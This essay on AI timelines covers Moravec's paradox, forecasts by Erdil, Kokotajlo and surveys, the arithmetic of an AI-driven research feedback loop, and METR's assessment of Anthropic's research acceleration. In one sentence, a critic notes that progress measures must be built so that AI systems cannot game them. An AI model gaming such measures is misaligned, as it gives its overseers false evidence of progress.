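The evidence on photographs is mixed. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but Erdil says they didn't match people at outlining the objects in a picture until the 2010s. That delay of about sixty years fits the evolutionary explanation, but progress was quick once researchers had large collections of labelled pictures and the chips to train on them, as the data explanation implies. METR's finding that models are poor at designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments favours the data explanation, because both skills are much too recent for evolution to have refined them.

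A better test would be a controlled experiment in which researchers give a model and a group of people the same amount of practice at two unfamiliar tasks, one that involves grasping objects and one that involves manipulating symbols. If evolution is the main cause, the people's advantage should be much greater in the grasping task.

The answer matters for forecasts because the two obstacles call for different remedies. Companies can buy more data by recording people at work or putting thousands of robots in warehouses. If people's advantage comes from a better inherited algorithm, developers would have to find an equally good one or compensate with much more data and computation.

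### How uneven AI was in 2026

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By contrast, the best model in June 2026 fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether AI can operate ordinary computer programs.

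The two scores come from different models three months apart, so the real gap in September was probably smaller. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score with the standard setup doubled between July and September. The way OSWorld 2.0 counts successes also affects the gap, because a model could get 92% of the steps right and still complete only about 20% of the tasks, as in Schaeffer's example of 20-step problems. Mathematics problems have many steps too, but a model can rework them before it answers, whereas a wrong click may change the file it is working on.

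Using a computer is as recent a skill as mathematics, so evolution doesn't directly explain why AI was worse at it. A shortage of data may explain it, because mathematicians publish their proofs but few people record how they move between a spreadsheet and an email program. A supporter of Moravec could answer that reading a crowded screen and keeping track of a goal depend on older abilities.

Household robots are further behind. Erdil expects them to do only simple jobs like folding laundry in 2027, yet Patel reports that he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by then.

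Even experts who know about Moravec's paradox find it hard to apply. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in October 2023 when a leading laboratory could build AI for each of 39 tasks. The researchers gave 33 of the tasks, including folding laundry, at least an even chance within ten years. The six they expected to take longer included wiring a house, but also proving theorems good enough to publish. Three years later, AI has contributed to a series of new results in mathematics, though many still need checking, while forecasters are still predicting when robots will do laundry.

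AI's progress looks much more even within office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sudden jumps in a few kinds of task ("crashing waves") from gradual improvement across many ("rising tides"). The study used more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, and found little sign of sudden jumps. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

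If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, at a quality that is just sufficient. They chose only tasks that a language model could attempt, so their result doesn't measure how far AI lags at physical work. Their forecast is also for most tasks rather than all of them. Suppose a job involves 20 different tasks and a model has the same independent chance of success at each. At 88% it would complete all 20 about 8% of the time, and at 97% about 54% of the time. Real failures probably cluster in the same few tasks, in which case AI would do most of the job reliably and the occupation would still need people to do the rest.

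### Erdil's case for a later date

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, uses Moravec's paradox to argue that the last part of the work will require the most resources. He forecasts when AI will be able to do remote work, meaning any job that people can do from home, which excludes most physical labour. His median is about 20 years, and he gives a 30% chance within ten.

Erdil observes that AI's advantage shrinks on tasks that people are better adapted to. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step web research. Remote jobs also involve using images and sound, remembering a long history and acting independently, and the models of early 2025 were weak at all three. He expects AI to need more computation for each of these abilities, until it is no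 cheaper than a person at the last tasks to be automated.

He therefore assumes that AI will at first need about as much computation as the brains of the people it replaces:

1. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second. At 10^15 for each brain, that matches four million people.
2. If chips keep improving at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations in 20 years.
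3. If the world then spends $10 trillion a year on computing, it gets about 10^26 operations a second.
4. That is roughly ten times the capacity of all human brains, so Erdil takes it as a reasonable point for AI's work to overtake people's.

Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's anchors applies here too, because a machine with a different design may not need as much computation as a brain to do a person's job. Erdil replies that AI revenue per chip was only about $10,000 a year, close to the average person's output worldwide, and hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had become far more capable.

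His second method compares Nvidia's revenue with the total pay for remote jobs, which he estimates at about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the exponential rate it had followed, it would reach that amount in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, though, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after adjusting for inflation.

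When Erdil wrote, Nvidia's growth rate was already falling, because revenue had been rising by about the same amount each quarter since early 2023. Revenue has risen much faster since then, reaching $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). If it doubled every year from there, it would reach $20 trillion a year in early 2032, about when Erdil's calculation without a slowdown puts it. One year of doubling doesn't show that revenue will keep doubling for five or six more. Revenue also measures companies' spending on AI, which may come long after AI could do the work, so Erdil's 20 years is partly a forecast about adoption.

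Erdil can forecast a late date for human-level AI without expecting low benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* cites him as someone who trusts benchmarks less as a measure of progress towards such AI. In the survey it analyses, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 scores about as accurately as people who expected it later, so the scores did little to settle which group was right about the date.

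Erdil's forecasts have still moved earlier. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, his median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063, compared with 13 years for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. By April 2025 his median for all remote work was about 2045, and by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. That is 23 years earlier than his 2023 forecast, and it covers more work if full automation includes physical jobs.

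Kokotajlo responds to arguments like Erdil's by saying that AI doesn't have to master every task one by one, because a system good enough at research could work out how to do the rest. Erdil's own 2024 list seems to support this, since it puts the abstract parts of AI research among the first things to be automated. But Erdil distinguishes those parts from the whole job, arguing that researchers work in messy conditions like everyone else, so automating all of AI research shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general.

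The answer also works better for office tasks than for physical ones. An AI researcher could write better software for a robot overnight, but somebody would still have to build the robots, and the robots would have to practise on real objects unless simulations were good enough.

### Every task and every occupation

The clearest sign that "all" is a treacherous word comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI since 2016. Everyone who takes part has published at a leading conference or in a leading journal. In October 2023 some of them, at random, got a question about tasks and others got one about occupations:

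- When will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?
- When will it be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers?

In both questions, Grace and colleagues asked people to consider what is feasible, not what society adopts, and to ignore cases like jury service, where being human is part of the job. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance in 2047 for every task, based on 1,714 people, and in 2116 for every occupation, based on 774.

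These dates should be close together. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The chance of automating every occupation by a given year should then be at least as high as the chance for every task. The researchers' answers imply the opposite, and they have done so in every round:

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
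|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives these dates and reports that AI Impacts still doesn't know why the difference is so large.

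Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This probably explains a small part of the difference, because it could explain all of it only if the researchers surveyed thought a disaster that halts science was very likely.

The order of the questions may matter more. People asked about occupations first gave separate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it, so they had a very hard job in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. People asked about all tasks had no such prompt and may have pictured a typical task, although the date depends on the hardest one. AI researchers also use "task" to mean a well-defined problem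 with a score, which may have made the question sound easier than it was. AI Impacts could test whether the order matters by asking half of each group to name the hardest case before they answer.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, but they describe the question about tasks as one about "most human professions", a definition that comes from an older survey. If the surveyed researchers had been asked about most professions, a much later date for all professions would be easy to understand.

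Wording can have large effects. Grace and colleagues gave some people probabilities and asked for years, and gave others years and asked for probabilities. Answers to the first version put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. The researchers also asked each person how much of the distance to human level the person's field had covered since they joined it. The median projection from those answers was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 for every occupation.

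So the researchers' 2042 deserves more weight than their 2098, though not a lot. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest survey replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers also came before nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

The American public shows a similar pattern. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then. Among staff at Anthropic, where the survey was carried out, the figures were 91% and over half. Many people have physical jobs, so they may be right, given Moravec's paradox. But people also know the awkward details of their own work and hardly any of a Nobel laureate's,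 which would make the discovery look easier by comparison.

### Most tasks, all tasks and the dates between them

Forecasters on the website Metaculus answer separate questions about a weaker and a stronger form of AGI. For the weaker form, one system has to hold a convincing conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and a set of language puzzles, and learn an old video game. For the stronger form, it has to pass a much harder conversation test, score highly in many academic subjects and in programming, and assemble a model car from its instructions. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weaker form and October 2032 for the stronger.

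The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May by a panel of experts (scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry) and superforecasters (forecasters with strong records). The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

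People can easily drop the condition when they quote the date. The experts give roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and their median would be later without the condition. They are also forecasting what the panel will agree on, and that agreement may come some time after the system does. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, pointed out that the institute had reported answers to an earlier question of this type as plain probabilities, and the institute corrected its report.

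| Forecast and when it was made | Physical work | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker AGI, July 2026 | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger AGI, July 2026 | A model car | October 2032 |
| Erdil, full automation, November 2026 | Probably all | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, every task, December 2024 | All | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Little or none | 2050, if before 2100 |
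| AI Impacts, every occupation, December 2024 | All | 2098 |

On Metaculus, the stricter definition has the later date, as it should, but this pattern doesn't hold across sources. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and got an earlier date than the Forecasting Research Institute did for non-physical occupations alone. Much of the difference between published dates must therefore come from who answered and how they were asked, so it isn't safe to compare one group's forecast for "all tasks" with another group's forecast for "most tasks".

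The gap between forecasts for the easier and harder targets is more informative when both come from the same people, or at least the same site. On Metaculus the gap is about four years, and Legg's gap between minimal and full AGI was three to six years. Gaps that short make sense if the advances that get AI to the first target also provide most of what the second requires. Erdil, who has argued for late dates for longer than most people in the field, now expects full automation two years before the AI researchers' date for automating every task and 58 years before their date for automating every occupation.

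## How AI-run research changes the forecasts

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Much of the gap comes from what each expects to happen as AI systems take over AI research. If AI still lacks many abilities, people would need a long time to develop them, but AI systems might need only a few years. The number of missing abilities therefore matters much less if AI systems do the research.

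The two men discussed this in a conversation that Patel published on 27 November 2026. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, said the main difference between them was how much each believes in a "software-only singularity", which other researchers call a software intelligence explosion. In his description, the number of chips stays fixed and the supply of real data stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems use both more efficiently for AI research. This produces still better systems, and the loop runs long enough to deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

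Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot. Patel reports that neither man considered the gap between their probabilities huge. Both thought even the lower probability was high enough to warrant a serious plan.

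### Why the loop speeds up or fades

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Researchers describe this with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort:

S = E^r

E is all the research effort so far, and S is how much useful AI work a given stock of chips can do, both scaled to start at 1. If AI systems do all the research and nobody adds chips, the amount of research done each month doubles whenever S doubles.

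With r = 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple for S to double. Each doubling therefore takes four times as much new work as the last, but research capacity has only doubled, so it takes twice as long. With r = 2, cumulative effort has to grow by only 41% for S to double. Each doubling then takes 41% more new work than the last, and with twice the capacity, it takes 29% less time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doubling time is constant when r = 1.

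The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took three months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |

The formula can't hold forever when r is above 1, because it gives infinite efficiency within a finite time. Eventually software must approach the best the chips allow, and r must fall. When r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop, and in the real world new chips would keep adding to it.

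Nobody has measured r for research that AI runs by itself. In a 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a feedback loop that soon fades and one that accelerates very rapidly. Past progress is hard to learn from because developers hired more researchers and bought more chips for experiments at the same time, and it isn't clear how much each contributed.

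### The slow part of research

The calculation above treats research as a single kind of work that AI can simply do more of. In practice AI may speed up some parts far more than others. If it makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged,

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

If AI makes 80 days of work in a 100-day project instantaneous, 20 days remain, so the project is five times faster. If it does the same for 95 days, five days remain and the project is twenty times faster. These are the maximum speed-ups from automating those shares of the work. If AI makes its share only ten times faster, the whole project is 3.6 times faster in the first case and 6.9 times faster in the second.

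Experiments may well be the slowest part of AI-run research, because writing code faster doesn't shorten a three-week training run. Researchers can partly get round this by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones. But small experiments would have badly understated the value of the transformer, because its advantage over older networks grows with scale. If the next big improvement's advantage also grows with scale, AI researchers will need a lot of computation to recognise it.

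Cotra uses a softer formula, in which the pace of software progress is the square root of research labour multiplied by the square root of computation for experiments. The two inputs matter equally, and neither puts an upper limit on the pace. A hundred times the labour gives ten times the pace even if nobody adds chips. Under the stricter rule, if experiments take half of the time and AI can't shorten them, research can never go more than twice as fast. Much of the dispute about bottlenecks is about which formula is closer to the truth. Cotra's is probably better for modest speed-ups, since researchers can replace some experiments with thought. It is hard to believe for extreme ones, because it implies that a million times the labour would give a thousand times the pace on the same chips.

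Judging what to work on and whether a result is any good may also slow research down. AI still seems to need people for this, since METR found models poor at designing evaluations. A laboratory running thousands of AI researchers would need a person or an AI system to decide which of their results to build on.

### Many checkable problems or one unknown idea

By the same arithmetic, AI-run research changes how complexity affects a forecast. Suppose AGI needs 20 discoveries in sequence. The first nineteen would take people two years each on average, and the last would take 20, for a total of 58 years. If AI makes all of them ten times faster, the wait falls to about six years. If it speeds up only the first nineteen, the wait is still almost 24 years. The ordinary discoveries then add little to the wait, and the date depends mainly on whether AI can speed up every discovery AGI needs.

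Automated research suits work that divides into many small problems with quick automatic checks. For example, agents can try thousands of changes to a training program and keep those that lower the loss. Hanson believes AGI requires many small insights, so he forecast that it was a century or more away with people doing the research. If AI does the research instead, the same belief could support an early date.

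AI researchers may help less if AGI depends on a single unknown idea. If Byrnes is right that imitation gives LLMs no clear way past existing knowledge, a million LLM researchers could try every variation on present methods without finding the algorithm he infers from the cortex. Half of the right idea might not lower the loss at all, so they would have no measurable improvement to guide them. Kokotajlo expects AI researchers to succeed here too. He thinks the limitations they remove will include AI's need for far more data than humans, a difference that Byrnes's algorithm is supposed to explain. Kokotajlo's view is more plausible if, as Christiano argues, valuable ideas usually appear early in a weak form, because a weak version gives a small improvement that a machine can measure.

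In late November, Patel answered several sceptics of his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. One of them, who uses AI at work every day, said he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that the well-specified programming they do best is a tiny part of the economy. He thinks AI research is one of the exceptions because, like mathematics, it has many measures of success that a machine can check. His examples include a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He expects AI that is especially good at this research to produce as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

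Another critic, Cindy Wu, replied that somebody first has to define the measure so that a system can't game it, then supply the data and practice environments. She considers this most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that methods spread far beyond the problems they were made for. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs. He said the main improvements in data have been better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers made without expert knowledge of other fields.

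His examples show that one good method can improve many abilities at once, which is a serious problem for forecasts that count the missing abilities and assume each needs its own discovery. But people chose the problems on which those methods were shown to work. Test scores can also easily mislead. Some models that did well on the second version of ARC-AGI failed almost completely on the third. Loss on unseen text is harder to game, but it doesn't show which abilities are missing.

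### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement of AI's effect on research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

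The central measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the result that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

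METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. People still run the research. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

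The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index also includes only tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work could be slower. The baseline period may also have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

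Readers also can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Anthropic was preparing for a public share sale that month, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress.

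A change of method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Reasoning models could explain an acceleration even if AI systems had contributed nothing to the research. They probably explain only part of METR's result, though. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's baseline already includes eight months of such models.

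### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI has sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works this out roughly as follows:

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If the growth of training compute hasn't changed, software has to supply all the extra progress. If software used to supply half of the total, it must now advance three times as fast, and if it supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. To allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up, she uses a range of two to three.
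2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. By her square-root formula, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in software, which makes it four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing boost just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she thinks the figure may be about ten.

She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually help less, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done.

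Cotra points out that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

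The amount of code is a more objective measure, but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. If coding was half of a researcher's work, nothing else got faster, and the two halves combine as in Cotra's formula, each researcher's output would have risen by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This assumes a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write longer programs, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

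### Why the September figures were lower

Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 with the same index because it added new models that Anthropic hadn't released, three of which finished training between July and October. The estimates are compatible, since 1.5 is a minimum and 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval.

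An earlier disagreement was more about presentation. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its progress "by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The factor of two matters because Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The difference between 1.9 and 2 is negligible for a forecast of AGI.

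Progress looks less dramatic in released models alone. Mowshowitz accepts that someone could see one jump in them, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate. Naam's finding of slow growth on OpenAI's research tasks also suggests less dramatic progress. METR's estimate comes from problems with clear answers, while Naam uses the ordinary requests that researchers give to agents. Both can be right if AI is improving quickly at the first kind of work and slowly at the second. In that case the feedback loop is weaker than AECI suggests, because it depends on AI doing ordinary research well.

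Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI does. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. Todd extrapolates from this data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. But if Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else got faster, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, so most of a doubling in speed would have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead. This fits METR's interviews, in which staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. Extrapolating to 100% also assumes that the last quarter of the work will be as easy to hand over as the first.

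### What a doubled pace does to the date

METR measured how much the pace of progress changed over one year, but a forecast depends on how the pace changes after that. Suppose that in November 2026 AGI was still 20 years away at the old pace.

| Pace from November 2026, relative to the old rate | Time to finish | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to 1.3 and stays there | 15 years | 2042 |
| Stays at 2 | 10 years | 2036 |
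| Is 2 in the first year, then doubles every year | 3.4 years | 2030 |

The last row resembles the reasoning behind the shortest forecasts. Cotra considers compounding the reasonable default, because better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation that would stop progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

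A doubled pace of progress doesn't show that r is above 1. When AI first starts to help, it adds a large amount of research labour, which speeds up progress whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, the gain then fades as ideas get harder to find. Erdil can therefore accept everything METR measured and still think an explosion unlikely. His argument from the abilities AI hasn't mastered would then still apply, and it leads to much later dates.

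Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year also depends on this loop. He gave the estimate in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, speaking as a private citizen though he had recently joined OpenAI's board. In a passage that Zvi quotes, he says his main short-term worry is that automating AI development will rapidly increase the quality and quantity of the labour that goes into it. His forecast doesn't require a great new idea. He has always expected AI to advance through a long series of modest improvements, and these would be enough if AI systems made them quickly. He also argues that superintelligence doesn't have to wait for household robots to catch up, because a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still outcompete people.

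Erdil also named Christiano as someone he disagrees with mainly about the software-only singularity. The next year or two of data should help settle that disagreement, provided evaluators get the same access. If r is below 1 and the chip supply doesn't grow much faster than before, Anthropic's pace should level off or fall even as AI takes over more of the research. If r is well above 1, the pace should keep rising.
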